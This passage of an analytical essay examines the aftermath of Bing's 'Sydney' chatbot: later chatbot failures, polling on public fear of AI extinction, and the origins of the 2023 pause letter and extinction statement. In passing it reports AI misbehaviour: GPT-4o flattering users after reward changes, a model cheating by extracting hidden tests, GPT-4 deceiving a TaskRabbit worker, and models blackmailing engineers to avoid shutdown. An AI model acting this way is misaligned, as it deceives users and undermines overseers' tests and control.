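Hostility became much rarer but didn't disappear, even at Microsoft, which had the most reason to have learned from Sydney. In February 2024, its Copilot told a user that it didn't care whether they lived or died. According to Fortune (2024), Copilot had already used an emoji against the user's request, apologized for the accident and then done it three more times. This looks a lot like the *Avatar* argument. After several broken promises, a character who doesn't care is a more natural continuation of the conversation than one who keeps making mistakes. In November 2024, Google's Gemini told a Michigan student who was using it for homework to "please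 die". Google called the reply nonsensical and said it had acted to prevent similar ones.

The best-known failure of April 2025 went in the opposite direction. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, it began to flatter people absurdly. Users posted replies praising terrible business ideas and applauding someone for giving up their medication. OpenAI started to withdraw the update after three days. It later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting flattery.

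This case is hard to reconcile with the defect reading. Sydney may have had too little training on human preferences, but GPT-4o went wrong because of how OpenAI used those preferences, so more of this training isn't always safer. OpenAI also had far more experience with it than Microsoft had in 2023, and it ran its usual checks. The automated tests looked good, and users in a trial seemed to like the new version. A few expert testers felt something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and released it anyway. The GPT-4o episode is also the closest example so far of what Klein was worried about, a chatbot that got worse because its makers trained it to please, although advertising had nothing to do with it.

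In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The company blamed a change to the chatbot's instructions that had been live for about 16 hours. In those instructions, xAI told Grok, among other things, not to be afraid of offending people who were politically correct, and to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. Microsoft had earlier named copying users' tone as one of the two causes of Sydney's behavior. xAI removed the instructions and published the new ones. Days later, users found that a newer version of Grok answered "MechaHitler" when asked for its surname, because it searched the web and found jokes about the incident. Bing Chat had picked up material about itself in much the same way.

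Each of these failures had an identifiable, mundane cause, and the companies dealt with the worst of it within days. That supports Scott's view of the individual incidents. But three other companies or products failed in new ways after Sydney had become famous, which counts against the idea that the industry had learned to prevent such failures. A defender of the defect reading can reply that each company was careless, but if every failure is taken as proof of carelessness, no failure could count against that reading. It would then be as circular as Branwen says the demand for warning shots is.

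Defects also recur in cars and aircraft, and people don't conclude that those machines are beyond human control. It matters more whether developers can find the defects before release and whether the systems can do much damage if they don't. By 2026 there was some bad news about the potential for damage. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and found the highest rate of cheating it had measured. In some cases the model had extracted tests that were supposed to stay hidden from it. Finding this before release is an improvement on February 2023, when most of the evidence about Sydney came from conversations after the launch. But the rules Sydney broke were mostly about what it should say, such as the one against revealing its code name, while GPT-5.6 Sol cheated at the work it had been given.

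## Did it change how much the public worried about AI?

Sydney probably made some people more worried about AI, but it is very hard to say how many. The most useful American poll series starts on 3 April 2023, when GPT-4 and the pause letter had also been in the news for weeks. People certainly noticed the episode, and Scott called Roose's article one of the most-read in the history of the Times. But reading about a chatbot that professed its love didn't necessarily make people think AI might kill everyone, and there is little evidence that the episode had a lasting effect on public opinion.

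### Attention, concern and belief

Claims about the public mood in 2023 often don't distinguish between *attention*, *concern* and *belief in extinction risk*. Attention is how much people read, write and search about a subject, which researchers measure with search volumes and counts of news articles. Concern is how much the subject worries people, which pollsters measure by asking them. Belief in extinction risk is how likely people think it is that AI will wipe out humanity.

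Attention to AI, worry about AI, and worry about human extinction from AI can change separately. A person might follow every Sydney story for fun without worrying, or worry a great deal about losing a job to AI without ever thinking about extinction.

### Two accounts of when the alarm began

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who thinks fears of AI have become a panic, says Roose's article was the turning point. She wrote in Techdirt that journalists had been debating copyright in AI-made images and students who cheated with ChatGPT, but that after the article, news outlets competed for the most frightening headline, until TIME put "THE END OF HUMANITY" on its cover in June. *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley, 2024) repeats the claim and adds that things escalated quickly afterward.

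Their examples don't fit this dating very well. They quote a headline in which the British tabloid the Daily Star warned that humans "could go extinct" because of superhuman robots, but it ran on 26 January 2023, before Microsoft launched Bing Chat. They also quote alarmed opinion pieces by Eliezer Yudkowsky, Max Tegmark, Dan Hendrycks and Yuval Harari, all published between 24 March and 31 May, after GPT-4 and the pause letter. These examples support their broader point that talk of extinction spread from tabloids to prestigious publications that spring, but they don't show that Roose started it.

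Weiss-Blatt takes her line about competing headlines from Grady and Castro (2023), *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution*, a report from the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. But Grady and Castro don't give Roose's article any special role, and Bing Chat is one of many examples in their report. They date the "early panic" to 2022, when an artist won a state fair competition with an AI-generated picture, and they attribute the later fervor to the popularity of ChatGPT. They also write that the Times told its readers the chatbot was "alive and in love with its reporter". This is unfair to Roose, who reported what the chatbot wrote and didn't claim that it was alive.

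Late in 2023, an AI governance researcher gave a rival account that did not list Sydney among the causes. The researcher said that interest in extinction risk rose quickly that spring, mainly because of GPT-4's release on 14 March, and that four later events added to it: the pause letter, a TIME article in which Yudkowsky called for a shutdown of AI development, Hinton's departure from Google, and the extinction statement.

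The researcher examined whether talk of extinction was drawing attention away from harms that AI was already causing, such as biased decisions and lost jobs, mainly using Google search data from January 2022 onward. In the causal model, general interest in AI drives interest in both extinction and present harms, and interest in extinction may also affect interest in present harms. When searches about extinction risk rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a series usually varies), searches about copyright fell by 0.3 standard deviations, and searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose by 0.3. Most of the other effects were too close to zero to mean much. Critics of present-day AI also gained Twitter followers at least as fast as before. The researcher admitted that the model probably left out other causes.

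None of this tests why interest in extinction rose. The analysis started from the list of events, and its result would have been the same with Sydney added. The omission shows that one well-informed person didn't think of Sydney as a main cause, but Weiss-Blatt, who is also well informed, did. Neither of them compared the weeks before Roose's article with the weeks after it.

### What the data would have to show

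Only 26 days separate Roose's article from GPT-4, and only 34 separate it from the pause letter. Sydney's influence should look different in those first 26 days depending on how much it mattered:

| If Sydney mattered | 16 February to 13 March | From 14 March |
|---|---|---|
| A lot | Searches and articles about AI as a danger increase, and so does worry in polls | GPT-4 and the letters add to a level that is already higher |
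| A little | People search for Bing and Sydney for a week or two, and worry barely changes | Most of the increase happens here |
| By preparing the ground | People search for Bing and Sydney for a week or two, and worry barely changes | Worry increases more than GPT-4 and the letters would have raised it alone |

A large effect would have been fairly easy to detect if pollsters had asked similar groups of people the same question in early February and again in early March. Monmouth University polled Americans about AI in January 2023, before the launch, but YouGov worded its April question differently, so any difference between the results would partly reflect the wording. Since 2021, the Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned or more excited. The answers help track general concern over several years, but the question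 isn't about extinction, and polls many months apart can't separate the effects of events that were weeks apart.

These gaps are common. Our World in Data notes that long-run, comparable opinion data on AI is rare and that most surveys cover a single moment.

It is much harder to tell whether Sydney made people more receptive to later warnings. Until 14 March, the result would look the same as if Sydney had had only a small effect. After that, measuring the difference directly would require a comparison with a spring in which Bing Chat never launched. A pollster could instead have asked people in April whether they had heard about Sydney, and checked whether those who had were more worried by the pause letter. Even this would be imperfect, since people who knew about Sydney probably followed AI news more closely.

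### Searches and headlines

Attention to AI was already rising steeply when Sydney appeared. *How popular is ChatGPT?* (Stewart, 2023) examined Google searches on 23 February, a week after Roose's article. Google publishes only relative search volumes, so Stewart compared AI with familiar subjects. Americans had searched for ChatGPT more often than for Taylor Swift since ChatGPT's release. Their searches for OpenAI had increased about fifteenfold, to roughly the level of searches for Samsung. Worldwide searches about AI had about tripled in less than a year, from the level of searches about dinosaurs to that of searches about birds.

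Searches about AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, were far less common. They had roughly quadrupled in two years but were still only about as popular as searches about colonizing the moon. Stewart couldn't tell from the graph whether ChatGPT had affected them. A ten-year graph is even less likely to show the effect of one week of Sydney stories, and Stewart doesn't mention Bing.

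For *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, Nerlich (2023) searched the Nexis news database on 8 June 2023 for articles that mentioned both AI and "existential risk". She found more than 2,000 in English since 2005, including about 200 in British newspapers, with a clear increase in interest from around 2017. She writes that the discussion "explodes" in 2023, and her account of that year mentions ChatGPT, Hinton and both public statements, but not Bing Chat.

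This fits the view that Sydney mattered little, but it isn't strong evidence, because Nerlich's search would miss an article that described a chatbot fantasizing about stolen nuclear codes without using the phrase "existential risk". A weekly count of articles that present AI as a threat, in whatever words, would be a much better test of Weiss-Blatt's claim.

The coverage was gloomy. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* cites an analysis of British headlines from early 2023, in which only 13% were about positive uses of AI. Without a matching figure for late 2022, there is no way to tell whether Sydney made the coverage gloomier.

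Researchers also disagree about how much the public searched for extinction risk after the letters. The AI governance researcher saw a rapid increase in the spring, followed by a return toward the earlier average. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, report that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low throughout, despite the pause letter, the extinction statement and an international summit on AI safety. Both findings can be right, because the first analysis put each search term on its own scale, which shows when interest rose but not how many people were searching. On that scale, a few thousand people can produce a large peak for a phrase that is rarely searched.

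### The polls of April 2023

On 3 April, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were "about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". Forty-six percent were concerned (19% very and 27% somewhat). The poll came 46 days after Roose's article, but only 20 days after GPT-4's release and 12 after the pause letter. Just before this question, YouGov had asked about a pause in AI development and quoted the letter's warning of "profound risks to society and humanity", so even respondents who had missed the letter in the news had just heard of it.

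Critics complained about this, so YouGov ran a second poll of 1,000 adult citizens from 7 to 11 April. This time YouGov moved the question about a pause to later in the survey, listed AI alongside eight other possible causes of extinction, and let people answer that AI couldn't end humanity. Ten percent chose that answer, but the share who were concerned was again 46%, so the order of the questions evidently hadn't mattered much.

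In the second poll, the 46% who were concerned about AI placed it fifth of the nine causes, behind nuclear weapons and world war (both 66%), pandemics (53%) and climate change (52%). A quarter of people were at least somewhat concerned that an alien invasion would end humanity. When YouGov asked about human extinction in general, before naming any cause, only 43% were concerned, fewer than were later concerned about AI alone. These answers are inconsistent, and YouGov concluded that naming a specific cause makes people more likely to express concern about it. The word "concerned" is also ambiguous, since some people may have meant that they thought extinction was likely, and others that it would be very bad.

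Rethink Priorities, a research organization, polled 2,444 American adults on 14 April and got much lower numbers with different questions. It estimated that 9% thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within ten years, and 22% within fifty. About 4% picked AI as the most likely threat to humanity's existence, and 72% worried little or not at all about AI.

Depending on the question, the share of Americans who feared extinction from AI that April was 46%, 22%, 9% or 4%. Differences like these would hide any plausible effect of Sydney unless pollsters kept the wording the same. None of these questions mentioned Bing Chat. A survey that did could at least show how many people had heard of it and what they thought of it.

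The British data are better because YouGov asked the same question before and after the episode. It asked people to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list. YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023) reports that 5% chose robots or AI in 2016, 7% in February 2022 and 17% around the beginning of June 2023. No other cause gained between the 2022 and 2023 polls.

This is good evidence that more people came to see AI as a threat to humanity, but the 15 months also included the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the pause letter and Hinton's warnings. The last poll came days after the extinction statement, when the prime minister was publicly responding to it. If Sydney had caused a fifth of the increase, its effect would be two percentage points, which would be hard to detect even with well-timed polls.

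Despite the increase, the share of Britons who thought an extinction event was likely in their lifetime stayed at around one in ten. Asked separately what came to mind first when they thought of AI, 17% chose its apocalyptic potential, while 52% chose everyday matters such as its effects on jobs and society. When a later British survey asked people to name causes of extinction without giving them a list, only about 9% named AI.

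### Did the worry last?

Grady and Castro describe a "Tech Panic Cycle", in which fear of a new technology grows, peaks and then fades as people get used to it. Their examples include printed novels, which newspapers blamed for suicides, and jazz records, which a physician blamed for tooth decay in 1927. In May 2023 they placed generative AI in the "Rising Panic" stage and advised governments to hold off on new laws aimed at it until the fear subsided. Later polls can test their prediction that fear of generative AI would rise further before fading.

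In November 2023, YouGov (2023) repeated its question about the end of the human race in a survey of 1,989 American adults. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports the result for late 2024, from 1,110 adults, and YouGov has two more results from 2025.

| When | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end humanity |
|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 46% |
| 7–11 April 2023 | 46% |
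| 20 November 2023 | 43% |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 2025 | 43% |

The prediction was quite accurate for about a year and a half. Concern fell by ten points, even though AI systems became much more capable. Concern then rose again. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that by September 2026 the share of concerned liberals had risen from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while among conservatives it had hardly changed, from 45% to 44%. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a review of many surveys, found mixed evidence on how feelings about AI were changing over time.

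These polls also fit poorly with the idea that people worry less about a technology once they know it. In April 2023, 63% of Americans who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. In late 2024, the figure was 36% overall but 49% among people who said they knew a great deal about AI. Using AI may not have caused the concern, since adults under 30 were also twice as likely to be concerned as those 65 and older, and they may use it more. But Grady and Castro's cycle implies that people who know AI better would be less concerned.

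Americans' worry about AI declined through 2024, which limits how much lasting influence Sydney could have had on public opinion there. Some people may have stayed worried because of it, but too few to prevent the overall decline.

### Do warnings of extinction persuade people?

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that direct warnings about extinction are a poor way to get the public to act, because people avoid thinking about their own deaths, find exponential growth hard to grasp, and have experienced nothing like an AI takeover.

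To test this, they surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. They wrote 18 messages about AI, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four messages. This method, called *maximum difference scaling*, prevents people from rating every message as important. Messages about jobs did best on average, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk came last.

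Warnings about extinction may still worry people, even though they came last of the six messages tested. The researchers were also looking for messages that would make people sign a petition or contact a representative, which is different from changing what people believe. They work for organizations involved in campaigning and policy, which gives them a practical interest in the answer but also a reason to want it to be accurate.

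If they are correct, Sydney should have been a much better story than most warnings about AI. It had a named person, a marriage and a Valentine's Day dinner, and readers could easily imagine having the same conversation. But it would have been a story about relationships and manipulation, as Roose presented it. In a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, Trippenbach and colleagues found that 60% were concerned about AI disrupting relationships and 57% were concerned about jobs. Sydney may have contributed to the worry about relationships without much increasing belief that AI could cause extinction, though newer stories about AI companions are a more likely cause of the worry measured in 2025.

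A later chatbot story apparently changed what people searched for. Trippenbach and colleagues report that searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when newspapers covered the suicide of a teenager, Adam Raine, and other suicides connected with chatbots. Nothing comparable happened after Sydney. However, Google scales each graph to its highest point, so a modest increase in February 2023 might not be visible next to a much larger one in 2025.

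### The surge of September 2026

In September 2026 a warning about AI reached far more people than most earlier ones. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and wrote that the two companies were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who had collected Sydney's threats in 2023 and now leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly supported him and put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%.

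*Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares the response to Coxon's post with the response to earlier resignations. Coxon's post passed 100 million views within days. Jan Leike's very similar post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 had 6.1 million, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 had about 1 million.

Coxon's argument wasn't new, so Lichtenberg looks to the audience to explain the difference. Opposing data centers, the buildings that house AI computers, had become the majority view in February and March 2026. By September, 64% of people in one survey said building them rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% worried about electricity prices. People were already angry at the AI industry when Coxon accused it of recklessness.

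Lichtenberg's other explanation is an *availability cascade*, in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, and so repeat it to others. The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein developed the idea, and it applies to true claims as well as false ones. The number of people who viewed Coxon's warning or read Roose is therefore little evidence of whether either was right.

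If Sydney made people more receptive to the warnings of spring 2023, its role was like that of the data centers in 2026. But pollsters had measured opposition to data centers months before Coxon resigned, while the effect of Sydney is mostly a guess. Lichtenberg also writes that when Hinton left Google, about ten weeks after Roose's article, there was "no meaningful public backlash to piggyback onto". If Lichtenberg is right, Sydney hadn't produced the sort of public anger that helped Coxon, although it could still have made people more willing to listen.

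The polls from September 2026 have some striking numbers:

- **Politico:** About two thirds of more than 2,000 adults saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity, and 17% were "almost certain" that it could, according to Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*.
- **Quinnipiac:** Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival.

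The questions in earlier polls differ too much from these to show whether Coxon caused the results. The Argument, an online magazine, polled 3,008 voters in late May and early June and found that only 27% thought extinction from AI was likely. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites a Yahoo and YouGov poll of 1,770 adults from October 2025, in which 53% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity. If all these polls measured the same belief, it would have halved between October and June and then more than doubled by September. It is much more likely that people respond differently to "likely", "somewhat likely" and "a moderate chance".

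The evidence of a real change is still better for September 2026 than for February 2023. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) covers a poll from 18 to 21 September, less than two weeks after Coxon resigned. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reports growing worry in Britain after that month's warnings. But some of the increase probably began earlier, as it did among Americans between March and June 2025.

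Greater worry about AI hasn't produced majority support for stopping it. In the Politico poll, 48% agreed that developers should pause, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. People can also worry about AI without making it a political priority. In The Argument's poll, 27% thought extinction likely, but 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. Quinnipiac's respondents were more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans.

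## Did it help bring about the pause letter and the extinction statement?

The people who organized the pause letter and the extinction statement explained their reasons at some length but hardly mentioned Sydney. They wrote about how capable AI systems had become and about companies racing to build stronger ones. Bing Chat was part of that race, but it had joined at its launch, several days before the conversations that made it notorious.

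### The text of the pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which is little more than a page long with five footnotes, does not mention Bing, Sydney or Microsoft. The letter's threshold for a pause, "more powerful than GPT-4", is a level of capability, so whether a model was polite or hostile would not have affected whether the pause covered it.

The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published nine days later, explained that the pause would not affect systems already on the market. Microsoft could have kept running Bing Chat unchanged, so the pause would have been an odd response if Sydney was what had alarmed the drafters. Nothing in the letter suggests that they chose GPT-4 as the limit because it was the model behind Sydney, although they might have.

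The footnotes list 16 books, papers and news articles. Most are general works about AI risk, such as Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Four came out between GPT-4's release on 14 March and the letter's date of 22 March:

- OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4
- a study of how GPT models might affect jobs
- an interview in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he was "a little bit scared" of AI
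- *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, in which researchers at Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4

The institute cited Microsoft's research on the capabilities of an early GPT-4 but didn't mention what Bing, which also ran on an early GPT-4, had said to users.

The passage in the letter most relevant to Sydney is a complaint about an "out-of-control race" to build digital minds that "not even their creators" could "understand, predict, or reliably control". Anyone who had read Roose's article could have thought of Sydney as an example. Murray (2023), writing for the University of California, made that connection at the time, discussing first ChatGPT, then the Microsoft chatbot that told a journalist to leave his wife, and then this sentence. But the institute didn't make the connection itself, and the sentence fits ChatGPT and GPT-4 about as well.

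The questions and answers are better evidence, because there the Future of Life Institute did give examples of what could go wrong. Researchers had shown that a model for designing drugs could invent biochemical weapons. In a test, GPT-4 had tricked a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit into solving a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots. Someone had died by suicide after talking with what the institute called a "GPT clone". The institute didn't include Sydney, though it would have fit the list and was probably more famous than any of the three examples. Perhaps the institute left it out because nobody had been hurt, or because many people had found it funny.

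### How the letter came about

The institute's staff wrote the letter in consultation with Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI nonprofits. The other signatories saw it only when the institute asked them to sign. Sydney could therefore have prompted a small group to write the letter, made thousands of other people willing to sign it, or both.

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and president of the Future of Life Institute, organized the letter. Six months later he told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected it to stop companies from building stronger models, and that their executives were caught in a "race to the bottom". The institute attributed the number of signatures to "a huge undercurrent of concern" that the letter had given voice to. Sydney may well have added to that concern. But in *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced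 AI* (2023), the institute credited its own letter with having "kicked off the global conversation about AI risk". This claim leaves very little credit for Sydney, although it is generous to the letter, and organizations tend to overrate what they have done.

The institute had already published an open letter about AI in 2015, when people were arguing about Bostrom's book, so it didn't need a chatbot scandal to write another. Nirit Weiss-Blatt considers Roose's article a turning point, but she also stresses how much support these groups already had. She writes in Techdirt that Elon Musk had supplied nearly 90% of the institute's funds, that Open Philanthropy had supplied over 90% of the Center for AI Safety's, and that effective altruism groups (which try to work out how to do the most good with their money) had spent half a billion dollars on the field since 2014.

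If so, the staff, money and contacts were in place well before Bing Chat. But funding doesn't explain why the institute acted in March 2023. GPT-4's release was more recent than Roose's article, and of the two, only GPT-4 appears in the footnotes.

Weiss-Blatt's history also includes a comparison with June 2022, when Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, told the press that the company's LaMDA chatbot was sentient. The story was big news, but journalists were skeptical and no comparable letter followed. So a strange chatbot in the news wasn't enough to prompt one. The comparison is imperfect, because LaMDA wasn't known for threatening people and ChatGPT, which made the subject feel urgent, hadn't been released.

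### The extinction statement

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* is a single 22-word sentence that puts the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It doesn't mention Sydney, but it doesn't mention ChatGPT or GPT-4 either, so the omission isn't evidence of whether the episode influenced it. In a short preamble, the center wrote that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that it wanted to show how many experts shared that concern.

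The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) quotes its director, Dan Hendrycks, comparing the moment to the time before the atomic bomb, when nuclear scientists were discussing what might come. He also said the public had not been thinking about pandemics before COVID-19. His argument for preparing before anything terrible happens does not depend on an incident having occurred. Hendrycks told Vincent, in *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*, that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are".

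David Krueger, a machine learning professor then at the University of Cambridge, first proposed the statement, according to CNN (2023). He had already been worried for more than ten years. In *Diary of a Doomer*, he describes watching Geoffrey Hinton's online course on neural networks in late 2012 and deciding that human-level AI was a couple of decades away. He had previously thought it would take at least a century. He then spent ten years arguing with other researchers, many of whom thought he was crazy.

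Krueger later told Canadian members of parliament that 2023 was a "watershed moment". The only product he named was ChatGPT, which he mentioned while regretting that AI companies had become so powerful that they were harder to regulate. In April 2023, before the statement came out, Krueger (2023) wrote in *Facing ai extinction* of an "unprecedented growth in AI abilities" and asked why more experts weren't speaking up.

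Hendrycks explained that experts had been worried in private. In the New York Times article *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, Roose (2023) quotes him calling the extinction statement a "coming-out" for some industry leaders. Hendrycks kept it short so that people who disagreed about the details could all sign. In *How existential risk became the biggest meme in AI*, he told Heaven that his group chose "extinction" because "existential risk" means different things to different people.

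The announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, expressed the hope of bringing the subject further into the *Overton window*, the range of positions that are politically safe to hold at a given moment (Fortune, 2026). If Hendrycks is right, the signatories mostly needed others to join them, rather than new evidence.

Sydney could have helped the extinction statement by making AI risk a less embarrassing subject, but the pause letter did that more directly and also supplied some of the statement's signatories. The Logic's *Doom Inc* (2023) describes an email with the subject line "Invitation to join Hinton, Bengio & Amodei", which Tegmark sent in late May to Ramón Brena, a retired AI researcher who had signed the pause letter. Any effect Sydney had on the letter would therefore have carried over to the statement in a weaker form.

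Sydney had targeted two of the reporters who covered the statement. Roose did not mention his own conversation with the chatbot in his Times article. He attributed the growing concern to recent advances in language models, which had raised fears about misinformation and lost jobs. O'Brien, whom the chatbot had compared to Hitler, wrote the Associated Press story and connected the worry to "a new generation of highly capable AI chatbots". Reporters often have good reasons to stay out of their news stories, but if people in the field had been telling Roose that Sydney led to the statement, it would have been odd for him to leave that out.

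Kevin Scott's signature is the most surprising, given that he compared Sydney to an ordinary bug. He evidently thought later systems might be dangerous without seeing Sydney as a sign of that danger.

Some critics think the companies had a less honest motive. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, argues that AI companies flood the debate with possible future risks, whereas cigarette companies defended themselves by sowing doubt about the science. Krueger answers, in remarks recorded on openparliament.ca, that these worries are decades old and that he had them before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. This is a good defence of Krueger's own motives, but it doesn't show why each executive signed, and neither explanation depends on Sydney.

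### Why Hinton and Bengio changed their minds

Bengio signed both documents and Hinton signed the statement, and their signatures made the documents hard to dismiss. Neither man had been known for such warnings before 2023.

Bengio had argued against fears about AI. He supervised Krueger's master's degree in Montreal, and Krueger recalls him saying that the fears reported after Bostrom's book came from people who "read too much science fiction". Bengio also sent his research group an article criticizing the Future of Life Institute's 2015 letter. In 2023, the institute consulted him about its new letter.

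In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio writes that when ChatGPT came out, he looked for its failures and found some, which suggested to him that AI was still far from being able to reason deliberately. Within a month or two, he was increasingly impressed. He concluded that the best systems had largely mastered language and were essentially passing the Turing test, in which a machine tries to convince people in conversation that it is human. Then GPT-4 showed clear progress in reasoning.

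All of these reasons are about capability. Bengio's change of mind was also under way before Microsoft launched Bing Chat, since a month or two after ChatGPT's release is the end of December 2022 or of January 2023. He took ChatGPT's failures as a reason to worry less. Sydney's failures were of another kind, but someone watching for signs of intelligence had no particular reason to focus on them.

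Hinton's reasons were similar. In a March 2023 interview, he said he had until recently expected general-purpose AI to take 20 to 50 years, but now thought it might take 20 or less. He called it "not inconceivable" that AI could wipe out humanity. After he left Google in May, he explained that copies of a digital model can each learn something and share it with all the others at once, which people cannot do. *Will AI kill everyone?* quotes him as agreeing in May that AI "could figure out how to kill humans".

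Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025) reports that Hinton also talked about misbehavior, citing language models that had tried to blackmail engineers to avoid being shut down. Sydney had threatened to blackmail someone in February 2023, but Hinton's best-known warnings that spring were about how much AI could learn and how soon. This only suggests that Sydney didn't influence him, since he gave many interviews and may not have mentioned everything that did.

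### Signatories who did mention Bing

Some people who signed the pause letter had talked about Bing Chat in public. Connor Leahy, a chief executive, told TIME that such systems were "alien", partly because they misbehaved and partly because nobody understood them. This is close to the letter's complaint that their creators could not predict or control them. Elon Musk wrote in February that the chatbot sounded like the AI in the video game *System Shock*, which goes haywire and kills everyone.

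Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had criticized language models for years, made the clearest connection between Bing and the pause letter. Around the time the letter became public, he wrote that he was worried about mediocre AI that was unreliable but very widely used, and gave Bing and GPT-4 as examples. He took no firm view on whether AI would become smarter than humans.

All three had strong opinions about AI before Bing Chat existed. Musk had been warning about it since 2014, and Leahy was already running an AI safety company. Sydney gave them a vivid example, but there is no sign that it changed their minds.

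Anyone whose mind Sydney changed is more likely to be among the tens of thousands of signatories who never published their reasons. Those reasons can't be inferred from the text of the documents either. For example, Schneier (2023) explained in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, a few days after signing the extinction statement, that he didn't think AI posed a risk of human extinction. He had read the statement as saying that AI was a risk like pandemics or nuclear war, which he thought was worth taking seriously but not panicking over.

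### The launch, without Sydney

Around the launch, before Sydney was in the news, Satya Nadella told The Verge that he wanted people to know "we made them dance", referring to Google. The remark was about competition.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used the Bing episode in his TIME article of 29 March. He had refused to sign the pause letter because he thought it asked for too little. He wanted governments to shut down all large training runs and, in a line that Techdirt quotes, to "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". The chatbot had by then threatened several people, but Yudkowsky instead cited what Nadella had said about Bing, complaining that the head of Microsoft would not talk like that in a sane world.

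Yudkowsky's article reached people who had probably never heard of him. Krueger's piece in New Scientist opens with the White House press secretary laughing at a question about whether "literally everyone on Earth will die", Yudkowsky's phrase.

Hinton linked Bing to his own alarm more directly. According to the New York Times article about his departure, he thought Google had been a "proper steward" of the technology until the previous year, careful not to release anything harmful. Then Microsoft added a chatbot to Bing and challenged Google's main business, and Google began racing to release the same kind of product. Hinton thought this competition might be impossible to stop. Four weeks after the article appeared, he signed the extinction statement. His account is the best evidence that Bing Chat influenced either document, though it concerns the competition between the two companies rather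 than anything the chatbot said.

The letter's central complaint, about an out-of-control race, seems to have depended more on the competition between Microsoft and Google than on Sydney's behavior. If Bing Chat had been polite from the first day, Nadella would still have boasted and Google would still have hurried, perhaps more, because a well-behaved rival would have been a bigger threat. Yudkowsky and Hinton could have made the same complaints, and the institute could have written the same sentence about the race. If Microsoft had instead kept the chatbot in a laboratory and published the transcripts, without starting a race, people would probably still have argued about whether it was dangerous, but the letter's complaint would have been much weaker.

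Even the launch deserves only part of the credit, because the AI race had already begun. The Times had reported in December 2022 that Google's management had declared a "code red" over ChatGPT, and Google announced Bard the day before Microsoft's event. Microsoft made the race faster and much more public.

### Cause, background or coincidence?

Sydney's behavior was probably not a direct cause of either document. The organizers were worried about AI before Sydney appeared, explained their timing by other events, and used other examples of AI going wrong. If the chatbot had never threatened anyone, both documents would probably still have appeared that spring with almost the same wording.

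Sydney more plausibly had an indirect effect, by making some people more willing to sign and some editors more willing to run the story. Murray's article shows that at least one writer at the time saw Sydney as part of the lead-up to the letter. But the effect could have been very small, and nothing yet rules out coincidence. There is better evidence that Bing's launch contributed, because Hinton and Yudkowsky both cited it when explaining what alarmed them, although ChatGPT and GPT-4 contributed at least as much to the AI race.

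Dated drafts would be the most useful evidence. If the institute began writing the letter between 16 February and 13 March, GPT-4's release can't have prompted it, and Sydney and the race become much more likely causes. A draft with a mention of Bing that was later cut would be even stronger evidence. For the extinction statement, it would help to know when Krueger first suggested it and what he wrote to the first people he asked. Someone could also ask a random sample of the signatories why they signed, without mentioning Bing.

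## Did governments respond to it?

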